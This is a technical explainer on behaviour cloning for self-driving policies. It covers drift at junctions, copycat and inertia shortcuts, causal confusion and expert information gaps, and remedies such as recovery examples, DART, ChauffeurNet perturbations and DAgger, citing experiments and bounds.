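A better comparison keeps the model and the junctions the same and changes only who drove the car to its present position. For 14 AlpaSim turns, the team placed py123d_garage at the human's recorded positions and checked whether the point two seconds ahead on its plan stayed inside a 1 m corridor around the human path. Inside the junctions, the point left the corridor on 4 or 5 of 182 frames (2–3%), compared with 8 of 69 (12%) when the model drove itself. Real and rendered images gave almost the same result at the recorded positions, so poor rendering doesn't explain the difference. The counts are small, and frames from the same turn are not independent. Still, the theory of drift predicts this pattern, in which a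 policy plans well from the expert's states and worse from its own.

### A few degrees of heading

The eight starts on HUGSIM help to locate the error. On 23–41% of the turns, depending on the model (69% for AutoVLA), the same model passed from some starts and failed from others. The approach to the junction rarely determined whether it passed. Ten metres before the entry, the car's heading in four starts out of five was within 2° of its heading in the passing starts, and two in five of those still failed. Gao and colleagues also paired failing and passing starts of the same turn. The failing car was further off the human heading than the passing car in about half of the pairs before the entry, but in 82% of them 5 m past it.

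To find out whether heading error causes failures, they then disturbed turns that a model normally passes. At the junction entry they either rotated the car on the spot or moved it 5 cm sideways. The table gives the number of runs that failed:

| Change at the entry | py123d_garage | The team's own | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| 4° towards the inside of the turn | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
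| 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

A 4° rotation therefore makes a model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passes, though the direction of rotation that causes these failures depends on the model. Four degrees matters because a car that never corrects it is about a metre off line after 15 m. The 5 cm shift shows that the outcomes don't flip at the slightest disturbance, but it is too small to show that position is unimportant.

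The second intervention instead tried to correct turns that had failed. The team measured the car's heading error against the human path and rotated each plan by that amount before passing it to the controller. The median rotation was only 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey, yet the rotations rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in a random direction rescued 3. Correcting the car's sideways offset as well did not help further. A real car could not use this remedy because it has no human path to compare itself with, but the result shows that the plans lacked a heading correction.

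Position seems to have mattered less than the usual account of drift suggests. When a failing car's plan first went wrong inside a junction, the car was typically 0.23–0.52 m from the human path, closer than the cars that completed their turns (0.81–0.86 m). The failing cars were still near the human path, but they had a small heading error that the next plans corrected too weakly. In the steering example, this corresponds to a k2 that is too small inside junctions, so errors compound with little covariate shift, at least in position.

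The tests gave little support to several other explanations. Giving the turn command earlier, supplying more accurate route points, and replanning more often each fixed at most two more failed turns than a dummy change did. Entry speed remains a possible cause, because capping it fixed 5 of 17 failed turns for the team's own policy, while the dummy change fixed 1 of 20.

The interventions covered only three models, and the results don't point to a single mechanism. By the criterion Gao and colleagues preregistered for the inward rotation, heading error played a causal role for their own policy but not for WA-JEPA. The results also depend on the controller. On 12 Odyssey turns that their policy had driven cleanly, it completed only 6 after the team switched to a controller like AlpaSim's. The switch also changed the side on which rotated cars failed. HUGSIM's 99 turns come from only 22 places,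 so most of the differences between models on HUGSIM could be due to chance.

### Turns the car never begins

Many of the failed turns involved no drift. On HUGSIM, WA-JEPA went straight or the wrong way in 136 of 200 failed starts, and DrivoR did so in 149 of 295.

WA-JEPA receives a left, right or straight command but hardly uses it. At T-junctions, changing the command from left to right moved the end of its plan by less than one degree, compared with about 80° for UniAD and AutoVLA. The training recordings are probably the cause. In 78% of their turns, the car's recent motion already shows that it is turning, and in most of the others the images show it. When the team set the command to "straight" on 300 NAVSIM test turns, WA-JEPA still followed the recorded turn on 279. It first needed the command when it drove itself to a junction where the road also continued straight.

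DrivoR follows its command only at low speed, because the human drivers it learned from had usually slowed down by the time they turned. On 110 missed turns, Gao and colleagues fed the network a false speed of 2 m/s. It then turned in 63 cases and passed 33. Raising the speed input by a similar amount instead produced one pass. Slowing the car itself to 2.5 m/s also made it turn in 63 cases, but it passed only 13 because it then stalled in the junction or swung into the kerb.

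### Copying the last action

A policy can depend on its own recent motion far more than DrivoR does. In the extreme case, it learns to repeat its last action instead of choosing the next one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the *copycat problem*.

Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 200 frames and pulling away on the 201st. A rule that repeats the previous action correctly predicts 199 of the 200 frames after the first, or 99.5%. A policy that looks at the traffic light but makes a random mistake on one frame in 100 gets only 99%, so the copying rule does better on the cloning loss. On the road, the policy that looks at the light would occasionally make a brief mistake while the light was red, but it would drive off when the light turned green. The copying rule would never start, because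 it would keep repeating its own braking.

The copying car ends up stationary at a green light, a state its expert was in for only one frame, so in that sense there is covariate shift. But the car hasn't left its path, and its rule was already wrong on the expert's own recording, in the one frame that mattered. Averaging the error over all frames hides this mistake.

Wen and colleagues argue that copying arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can work out the previous action from its input. Driving easily meets the first condition. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports how much the steering and acceleration commands changed from frame to frame in 100 hours of CARLA recordings. On scales from −1 to 1, the combined change was below about 0.03 in 69% of cases and above about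 0.3 in only 9%. Two successive camera frames meet the second condition because they show whether the car is moving and turning. If the network sees only one frame, a speed reading can also meet it.

Another sign of a copying policy is that its actions are more predictable than the expert's. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, first on the expert's actions and then on the cloned policy's. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six of their simulated robot tasks. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. Clones tended to perform worst on the tasks where they were most predictable relative to the expert, and some cloned robots never moved from their starting position.

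Adding past frames usually improves a network's fit to recordings it has never seen, but its driving gets worse. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data and does badly on new recordings.

### Causal confusion and the inertia problem

Researchers observed the effect well before it had a name. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists reports going back to 2006 of policies that did worse with past frames than with the current frame alone. It treats "copycat problem", "inertia problem" and "causal confusion" as names for the same thing, although causal confusion is a broader term.

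de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, introduce causal confusion with a dashboard. One network sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A second network sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, so when the network drives, nothing turns it on. The second network has less information and drives better, because it has to look at the pedestrian.

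Their experiments followed the same pattern. They added the previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies that didn't, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that could see the number played worse than the one that couldn't, even though it fitted held-out recordings better.

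de Haan and colleagues also reprint driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one of two otherwise identical policies received the car's past positions:

| | Error measure on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

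The collision counts vary widely between runs, but the policy that looked worse on the recordings drove better on every measure. Both policies had trained on data with deliberately perturbed driving as a precaution against drift, but this had not prevented the problem.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues then found the standing-still version in a realistic driving task. Their NoCrash benchmark sends a car along 25 routes in CARLA with no, regular or dense traffic. An attempt fails at the first significant collision or when time runs out. Their policy took a single image and the car's speed as input. Cars that are stationary in the recordings nearly always stay stationary in the next frame, so the policy learned to link low speed with no throttle. It stopped too often and then struggled to restart. Codevilla and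 colleagues called this the *inertia problem* and counted it whenever the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds of an attempt.

The share of attempts that failed because of inertia rose with the amount of training data, and most of the best results came from training on 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100. Extra hours of ordinary driving add many more frames where the shortcut works than where it fails.

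### Removing the shortcut

Engineers could remove the misleading input if they could identify it. De Haan and colleagues search for it by training one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then either run the network with different subsets and compare the rewards, or ask an expert about the situations where its choices differ most between subsets. They report needing far fewer expert answers than DAgger, which asks the expert to label the states the policy reaches. But the method first needs the image broken down into separate factors, and n factors give 2^n possible subsets. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need neither expert answers nor rewards, only the ability to choose the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert.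 They tested it on two simple control problems, balancing a pole and moving an arm.

The policy still needs information about the car's recent motion, because a single image doesn't show how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing. Wen and colleagues therefore train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to make that difficult. The second network is also given the correct next action, so the policy has an incentive to discard only the information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one.

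Chuang and colleagues use a simpler arrangement. One part of their network takes the past frames and predicts only the change in action, a_t − a_(t−1). At the red light, this change is zero for 199 frames and jumps on the last, so the previous action is little help in predicting the jump. A separate part takes only the current image and the first part's features, and outputs the action. They report better results than earlier methods in CARLA and in simulated robot tasks. One of those earlier methods gave some training frames more weight. If the frame in which the car pulls away counted 200 times, the copying rule would be right on only half of the weighted data.

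Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well. To do so, it has to notice what makes cars go fast or slow, such as free space, bends and traffic lights. These are the success rates in percent, with and without the extra prediction, for the town and weather used in training and for new ones:

| Traffic | Training conditions, without | With | New town and weather, without | With |
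|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

Codevilla and colleagues added speed prediction to reduce inertia, but some cars still got stuck. Speed prediction is an auxiliary task, as future-image prediction often is, so the result bears on whether prediction reduces drift. However, a higher success rate alone can't show whether a prediction task has reduced drift or copying.

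KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) describes training py123d_garage to avoid two shortcuts. One is relying on the car's current speed, which tends to make the policy hold that speed and brake too late. The other is steering towards the *target points*, positions 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on the planned route, even when they lie off the road. KE:SAI adds the speed and target points in stages. The network first learns to recognise roads and objects without either input, then learns to plan with the speed but no target points. It receives the target points only in the last stage, where KE:SAI drops each one with a probability of 91%, leaving about three-quarters of the examples with none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

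The policy also sees a frame from one second earlier. Without it, the speed reading would be the only clue to motion, though many reports describe harm from past frames. KE:SAI found that, with the same amount of computing, adding the target points late worked better than including them from the start.

The turn tests give an outside check on this recipe. Py123d_garage had the most consistent results across the three simulators of any released model. The earlier version, trained without target points, had a lower pass rate on turns, by 7 percentage points on AlpaSim, 19 on Odyssey and 29 on HUGSIM. However, the finished policy still stalled in 115 of its 310 failed HUGSIM starts. Gao and colleagues did not trace the cause, so it is unclear whether the inertia problem was still responsible for those stalls.

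### When the expert knows more

Some failures come from the expert having information the policy lacks, rather than from the policy's own behavior. In simulators, the expert is often a program with access to the exact position of every object, including those the camera can't see. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the training data pairs an image of a clear road with the label "brake". If one in 20 such views hides a pedestrian, a network trained on squared error will brake at 5% of full strength in all of them. That is too weak to stop for the pedestrian and unnecessary in the other 19. More data of the same kind would only bring the network's output closer to 5%.

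*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three such gaps in CARLA. The hidden pedestrian is a case of *visibility asymmetry*. With *uncertainty asymmetry*, the expert has other cars' exact speeds, so it can safely pass through narrow gaps that a policy working from estimates should not attempt. With *intent asymmetry*, the expert follows a detailed route while the policy gets a single target point, which doesn't always show which lane the policy should be in.

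To measure the first two, they changed only the expert. The new expert ignored road users and traffic lights outside the policy's camera view, drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and kept a larger margin from oncoming cars when turning across traffic. They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from the new expert. The network's Driving Score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes about 2 km long, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive's short routes. The new expert itself scored no better than the old one, so the gain came from demonstrations the policy was better able to follow.

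The gap in intent is also linked to drift. The policy tended to steer straight for its target point, sometimes into another lane regardless of the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues weakened this habit by feeding the point into the network earlier and adding the previous and next points. The Longest6 score rose further, to 42.1, but the car also strayed from its route more often. Steering towards the target point brings a drifting car back, so the habit had masked weak lane-keeping. The lane-centre points in Kieto's project may have helped that policy in the same way. Poor performance without route points can therefore be a sign of drift that the points had masked, but the car may also just not know where to go.

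Human drivers also have advantages over a camera-only policy, such as remembering a cyclist they just passed. Engineers can't remove that knowledge from existing recordings as they can with a program, so the practical remedy is to give the policy more inputs.

### Which test identifies which failure

Comparing plans from recorded states with plans from the policy's own states, as Gao and colleagues did, is a good start but can't separate drift from copying. A car stuck at a green light also errs on nearly every frame of its own drive. Each kind of failure needs a test that changes its suspected cause and leaves the rest alone:

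| Failure | Errors on the expert's recordings | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Small | Rotate or shift the car slightly and see whether it returns to its line. Correct the plans of failed drives, with random corrections as a control. |
| Copying | Small on average, large where the expert's action changes | Alter the speed or past frames fed to the network and keep the current image. Check whether its actions are more predictable than the expert's. |
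| Other causal confusion | Small | Cover or change the suspect input, such as a brake light. |
| Ignored command | Small | Swap left for right at a junction where both are possible. |
| Missing information | Remain however much data is added | Give the policy the missing input, or take it away from the expert, and retrain. |
| Unfamiliar conditions, such as rain | Small on familiar recordings, large on recordings of the new conditions | See whether the error is already large in the first second and stays the same size. |
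| Poor path tracking | Small | Pass the same plans to a different controller. |

More than one of these tests can be positive for the same policy. WA-JEPA ignores its turn command, and it also fails some turns after a 4° rotation towards the outside. Chance in training also affects how a policy fails. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in their random seed, and one crashed into other vehicles more often while the other tended to stop and run out of time. Results from a single trained network may therefore be misleading about the method used to train it.

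A lower score on longer routes is not a reliable sign of drift either. Suppose a policy always finishes its route and causes a collision at random every 2 km on average, with no mistake making another more likely. With a penalty factor of 0.6 per collision, its average Driving Score would be about 97 on 150 m routes and 67 on 2 km routes, although it drives equally well on both. To detect compounding, the tester has to check whether errors become larger or more frequent later in a drive, comparing stretches of the same kind of road.

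## Training on examples of recovery

A policy that drifts was trained on too few examples of how to get back on course, so the obvious remedy is to add more. A *recovery example* pairs an off-course state with an action that leads back to the expert's path. Engineers usually make these examples by altering ordinary recordings and calculating each new action label with a formula, so no expert has to look at the new states.

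The steering example suggests how much this could help. Estimating k1, the car's response to its offset, took about 5,000 independent frames when the car's positions scattered by 10 cm around the line. The number of frames needed is inversely proportional to the square of the scatter, so it would drop to about 50 if the positions scattered by 1 m.

### ALVINN's shifted images

ALVINN steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its network took in an image of 30 by 32 pixels and had five hidden units and 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Its developer, Dean Pomerleau, first trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn road images because a suitable set of real ones would have been difficult to collect. The trained network drove the van along a 400 m path at walking pace. But the drawings took six hours to compute, and a network trained on gentle bends performed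 poorly at a sharp one.

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau replaced the drawings with live video from a van that a person was driving. He saw that the person would keep to the middle of the road, so the network would never learn to recover from a mistake. His software therefore shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 m to one side and up to 6° off its heading. The label for each new image was the steering direction that would take the van from its apparent position to the point the driver had been aiming for, a fixed distance ahead.

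This rule amounts to a lane-keeping controller. If the car follows a circular arc to a point D metres ahead, the bicycle model gives

correction = −(2L/D²) · offset − (2L/D) · heading error

For a car with 2.7 m between its axles and a point 20 m ahead, this gives k1 = 0.0135 rad/m and k2 = 0.27. These are close to the gains that kept the car in its lane in the steering table (0.01 and 0.33). In effect, the engineer writes the feedback by hand, and the network learns to apply it from images.

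*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that shifted the images by up to 1.75 m either way but did not rotate them. Shifts alone teach the policy how to respond to offset, so it has to learn how to respond to heading from the driver's ordinary corrections. The response to heading damps the motion, and a policy with too little of it would weave from side to side.

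Training took about five minutes, while a person drove at 4 mph. The software kept 200 examples in memory and replaced 15 of them with each new camera image. About 50 of these updates were enough, so the network learned from about 50 real images and 700 altered ones. It then drove on dirt tracks, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway for up to half a mile at a time, at speeds up to the van's limit of 20 mph. Pomerleau later reported a top speed of 55 mph in *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1993). Neither of the two articles on training compares the result with a network trained without shifted images, so they show that the method worked but not how much the recovery examples contributed.

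Training on shifted images did not stop the network from relying on misleading cues. On a faint dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When the van drove back the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved across the road. The shifted images had not prevented this because each one showed the same ditch in a position that agreed with its label.

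### NVIDIA's side cameras

Extra cameras can record some shifted views directly, without image processing. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. They treated images from the left and right cameras as what the central camera would see if the car had strayed sideways. For other sideways shifts, and for all rotations, their software altered the image from the nearest camera. It chose the size of each change at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human driving. The new label was the steering that would return the car to its proper position and heading in two seconds.

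Yang and colleagues, who made their synthetic failure cases in the same way, give a simple formula for the label of a side-camera image:

new angle = driver's angle + arctan( d / (s · t) )

Here d is the distance from the side camera to the central one, s is the speed and t is the time allowed for the return. With a camera 0.508 m from the centre, a speed of 10 m/s and a return time of 2 s, the car covers 20 m while it returns, so the correction is arctan(0.508/20), or about 1.5°. If the driver was steering 2° to the left and the image comes from the right-hand camera, the label is 3.5° to the left. At 20 m/s the correction would be half as large. Yang and colleagues allowed only one second, which makes the correction 2.9° at 10 m/s. With these examples their car drove by itself, though they give no counts.

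The NVIDIA team recorded about 72 hours of driving and kept only the parts where the driver stayed in a lane. They first tested the network in a simulator that replayed recorded video and altered each frame to match the position the network had steered to. Whenever the simulated car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, and defined

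autonomy = (1 − 6 · interventions / elapsed seconds) · 100%

Ten interventions in ten minutes give a score of 90%. A car that continually wanders by 90 cm scores 100%, so the measure doesn't detect drifting within the lane. The simulator also altered its images by the same method as the training software, so the network was tested on distortions it had already been trained on.

In road tests, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, that would be one every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on a divided highway without a takeover. These results were striking for a network of 250,000 parameters in 2016, but they cover only lane keeping. Like Pomerleau, Bojarski and colleagues report no test of a network trained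 without the recovery examples.

### Noise while the expert drives

Another way to get recovery examples is to push the expert off course and record the response. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's controls during the demonstration. The expert has to correct the resulting errors, so the labels come from real behaviour instead of a formula.

The difficulty is to choose the noise. Ideally it would push the expert into the states that the finished policy will reach, but nobody knows those states until the policy exists. DART approaches them in rounds:

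1. The expert gives some demonstrations, and a first policy trains on them.
2. The software compares this policy's actions with the expert's and measures how large the errors typically are and which controls they affect.
3. It gives the noise the same pattern, scaled to a guess at the finished policy's total error.
4. The expert gives more demonstrations under this noise, and the policy retrains on all of them.

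Laskey and colleagues support the method with a bound. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss on its own states differs from its loss on the noisy expert's states by at most

T · √(KL / 2)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's drives differ from the expert's. An expert without noise would never produce the policy's slightly different drives, which makes the divergence infinite. Gaussian noise makes it finite. That is an improvement on paper, but the loss cannot exceed T anyway, so the bound is informative only while the divergence is below 2. Each further step of a drive adds to it.

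The experiments are more persuasive. On four simulated walking and running robots, DART did as well as DAgger. On the most complex, a humanoid, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. The noise lowered the expert's reward on the humanoid by 5%, while DAgger had to run policies that earned 80% less than the expert. In a second test, four people taught a real robot to push groceries aside and reach a mustard bottle. After 40 demonstrations from each person, the robot succeeded in 49% of attempts with plain cloning and 79% with DART. Doubling the variance of the noise lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because the demonstrators found the noise too hard to counteract.

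None of the robots drove on a road, where DART has a weakness. It adds noise that matches the policy's errors in size, but it redraws the noise at every step, so the effects partly cancel. In the steering example, a constant bias of 0.2° moves an uncorrected car 1.03 m in two seconds, while random errors of the same typical size, redrawn ten times a second, move it only about 0.27 m. Stronger noise would make up the difference, but it would mean shaking the steering of a real car in traffic.

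### Perturbed paths in ChauffeurNet

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, avoided both distorting images and shaking the wheel by training a policy that doesn't take camera images as input. Their network, built at the self-driving company Waymo, instead takes a drawing of the scene from above, showing the map, the route, the traffic lights and a box for every road user. A separate perception system supplies the contents of the drawing. Moving the car half a metre in such a drawing is easy and introduces no distortion.

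Bansal and colleagues cloned a policy from about 60 days of continuous driving, but it would still get stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit the car. They therefore made recovery examples from whole paths. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to 0.5 m along and across the road, turned the car there by up to 60°, and fitted a smooth curve through the original start, the new midpoint and the original end. The car strays in the first half of the new path and comes back in the second half. They discarded curves too sharp to drive and gave the remaining examples a tenth of the normal weight, so that the network would not learn to drive erratically.

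Some of these paths run into another car or over a kerb. Bansal and colleagues kept them because the real recordings contain no collisions to learn from. A network that copied every path would copy the collisions too, so they added penalties for any overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users, for leaving the road, and for straying from the shape of the target path. The network also had to predict how other road users would move and where the road was. For a random half of the examples, they switched off the cloning loss, leaving only these additional losses.

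They tested the ingredients one at a time in closed loop, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Training | Started off course before a bend | Parked car at the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | never recovers | hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck |
| Perturbed paths added | recovers at the lower speeds | hits it about half the time |
| Penalties and extra predictions added | recovers at the lower speeds | hits it about half the time |
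| Same, with the cloning loss at half weight | always recovers | hits it about half the time |
| Same, with the cloning loss off for half the examples | always recovers | hits it 10% of the time |

The middle column is unusually direct evidence that training on recovery examples corrects drift. All the policies handled ordinary lane following, stop signs and red lights, so they differed only once the car was off its line. Training on perturbed paths did not stop the policy from hitting parked cars. Only combining the penalties with the switched-off cloning loss did. Behind a slow car, however, the policy trained with that combination twice tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road, and the version with the cloning loss at half weight did better.

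In an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples of expert driving, the full policy matched the expert less closely than plain cloning did, although it drove far better. When Bansal and colleagues ran the test on perturbed examples, plain cloning had larger errors than the policy trained with perturbed paths. An open-loop test can therefore show that a policy hasn't learned to recover, if the test includes off-course states. The full policy also drove a real car, handling turns and stop signs, but its developers judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

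### Redrawing the camera image

A policy that drives from camera images needs a believable picture from the new position. NVIDIA's software had no 3D model of the scene, so it treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. If the camera is 1.4 m above the road and the car moves half a metre sideways, a pole 10 m ahead should shift by 2.9° in the image. Under NVIDIA's assumption, the foot of the pole shifts by 2.9°, a point 0.7 m up shifts by 1.4°, and everything above 1.4 m stays where it was, so the pole leans. Bojarski and colleagues say that such distortions did not cause much trouble in training. However, the distortions grow with the size of the shift, and a network could learn to use leaning poles as its cue to recover, a cue that would be missing when a real car drifts.

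Later methods rebuild the scene in three dimensions and render it from the new viewpoint. The images look real near the recorded path, but *RAP* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are slow to produce and develop visible faults when the view moves far from it. Its own method draws lanes as lines and road users as coloured boxes on a black background, using the positions that annotators have already marked in the recordings. The drawings are not realistic, but their geometry is right from any viewpoint, at least for the marked objects. Replacing the black background with a realistic split between sky and ground made the planned paths less accurate, raising the average error from 0.91 to 1.33.

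The network still has to drive from real photographs, so Feng and colleagues train it on pairs of images, a photograph and a drawing of the same moment, to produce similar internal features for both. They also train a second network to identify from those features whether the image was a photograph or a drawing, and train the first to make the two indistinguishable. What the policy learns from drawings of a displaced car should then carry over to photographs.

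To isolate the recovery examples, they trained on 85,000 real samples with and without 8,500 perturbed ones, in which the recorded path had random offsets along and across the road:

| Training data | NAVSIM v1 (PDMS) | NAVSIM v2, two-stage (EPDMS) |
|---|---|---|
| Real samples only | 92.5 | 32.5 |
| With perturbed samples | 92.5 | 36.9 |

One would expect this pattern if the examples teach recovery, because only the second stage of v2 starts from displaced positions, where recovery matters. Feng and colleagues give one score per condition, with no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the 4.4-point gain may be luck. They also did not try adding 8,500 ordinary samples instead, but the unchanged v1 score makes it unlikely that more data alone explains the gain.

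The second stage also favors models trained on perturbed examples, because it starts the car in the same kind of displaced state. Even so, the lane-keeping score of Feng and colleagues' largest model fell from 94.7 in the first stage to 52.3 in the second. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because a car that starts up to 2 m from the line needs time to return.

The benefit was much smaller on Bench2Drive, a full closed-loop test. A small RAP model trained with redrawn images and perturbed samples completed 37.3% of the 220 routes without an infraction, compared with 35.9% for iPad, an earlier planner from which RAP takes part of its design. The difference is three routes, which could easily be due to chance.

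### What a better picture leaves unsolved

Even with a perfect image, the label has to come from a formula, and reasonable formulas give different angles. For the side camera 0.508 m off centre at 10 m/s, Yang and colleagues' formula gives 1.5°. If the front wheels of the example car held that angle for two seconds, the car would move 1.9 m sideways, nearly four times too far. Following an arc to a point 20 m ahead, as in ALVINN, takes only 0.4°. Returning to the line and ending parallel to it, as NVIDIA's label requires, takes about 0.8° towards the line for one second and 0.8° the other way for the next. All of these start in the right direction, and a network that chooses a new angle many times a second can tolerate some error in its size. But the choice of formula determines whether the car returns gently or swings past the line, and that choice can't be checked against the recordings.

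These formulas also ignore other traffic. If a driver passes a cyclist with a metre to spare, the shifted image shows the car half a metre closer, but the label is still an unhurried return over two seconds, when a human in that position might brake or swerve at once. Other road users don't react either. ChauffeurNet's perturbed examples move one car and leave everyone else on their recorded paths, even a driver in the next lane whom the car drifts towards. This does little harm over half a metre and two seconds. In a merge, where each driver's move depends on the other's, it could teach the policy to respond wrongly, and Bansal and colleagues expected such situations to need practice in simulation. A simulator, whether hand-built or learned, can at least let the other cars respond.

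The perturbations may also miss the policy's own mistakes. Engineers choose them at random from a range that seems sensible, but a network tends to make the same errors in the same places. NVIDIA discarded every turn from its training data, so the network could learn nothing about junctions from its recovery examples. ChauffeurNet shifts the heading by up to 60° to either side, with every angle equally likely, so before the examples with the sharpest curves are removed, only about one perturbed example in 15 is within 4° of the recorded heading. Errors that small were enough to spoil turns in junction tests by Gao and colleagues. Recovery data taught their policy to correct the pushes they injected but did not fix the turns it failed without being pushed.

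## Training on the states the policy itself reaches

Recovery examples cover only the mistakes an engineer expects. To collect data on the policy's other mistakes, engineers have to let it drive and have an expert supply the right action in the states it reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

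### How DAgger works

DAgger trains a policy in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and a first policy trains on the recording, as in ordinary cloning.
2. The car drives again under a mixture of expert and policy. At each step a weighted coin toss decides whose action moves the car: the expert's with probability β, the policy's with probability 1 − β.
3. The expert gives an action for every state the car visits, including those where the policy was in control.
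4. The new pairs join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. At the end, the engineers keep whichever policy did best in validation.

The simplest version sets β to zero after the first round, so that the policy does all the driving. Letting the expert do some of the driving for longer can help, because an early policy makes crude mistakes that later ones won't repeat, and labels for the states those mistakes lead to are mostly wasted. β only has to shrink fast enough that its average over the rounds approaches zero.

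In the steering example, a policy that responds to its offset with the wrong sign is hard to tell from a good one on the expert's recordings. But when that policy drives, the car is 1.9 m off its line after four seconds. At that offset, the fault makes the steering wrong by about 2.2°, which is obvious once the expert has labelled the state. Worse faults carry the car further off its line and have more effect on the next round of training.

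### Why the cost grows with T instead of T²

Under certain conditions, DAgger produces a policy for which

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + u · T · ε + a constant

where T is the number of steps in the drive. The error rate ε is measured over the states from all rounds, and it belongs to the best single policy that training could have chosen with hindsight. The number u is the price of one mistake. To find it, let the car take one wrong action, give the expert the wheel for the rest of the drive, and add up the extra cost. The largest extra cost that can arise this way is u.

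The first half of the proof compares a series of drives in which the policy takes one more step each time before the expert takes over. The expert takes all T steps in the first drive, and the policy takes all of them in the last. Each extra step adds cost only if the policy disagrees with the expert at that step, and it adds at most u, because the expert drives from there on. Over T steps, the total added cost is at most u·T times the policy's error rate.

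That argument also holds for a cloned policy, but it depends on the error rate on the states the policy itself reaches. Cloning makes the error small on the expert's states but doesn't limit it on the policy's own states.

The second half shows why collecting the data closes this gap. In each round the policy meets states it didn't train on, where it may do badly, and those states then join the data. As the dataset grows, each round changes the best-fitting policy less, so successive policies become more alike and reach similar states. Eventually the newest policy has in effect trained on its own states, because its near-identical predecessors visited them. In the theory of online learning this is a *no-regret* property, which means that, averaged over N rounds, the policies' error on their own new states exceeds that of the best fixed policy by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/N. At least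 one policy must do as well as the average, and the guarantee applies to that one. Keeping the old data is essential, since a policy trained only on the latest round could learn to return from the left and forget how to drive in the centre.

If the expert needs 20 steps to undo any mistake, u is 20. For the earlier example of a minute's driving with ε = 0.001, the limit is then 12 extra bad steps plus the constant, compared with 180 for cloning. If the expert cannot undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the limit again grows quadratically with T.

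The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have. The number of rounds should also grow roughly in proportion to u·T, which would mean thousands of rounds for that minute of driving if the constants are near one, but the experiments described below used between three and twenty. If the policy lacks information that the expert has, ε stays large no matter how many rounds there are.

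Steering angles again need separate treatment, because the policy almost never matches the expert's angle exactly, so counting disagreements makes ε close to 1. Ross and colleagues also cover the case where the cost is the size of the error. In that case, the total steering error over the policy's own drive grows at most in proportion to T. This doesn't guarantee that the car stays on the road. However, the exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it concerns learners that see only the expert's recordings.

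### Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track, Star Track, floats in space, so karts can fall off, and the game then puts them back in the middle of the track. The policy calculated the steering five times a second as a weighted sum of the colour values in the screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a human supplied the steering labels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, to the training data, and the policy did all the driving from the second round on.

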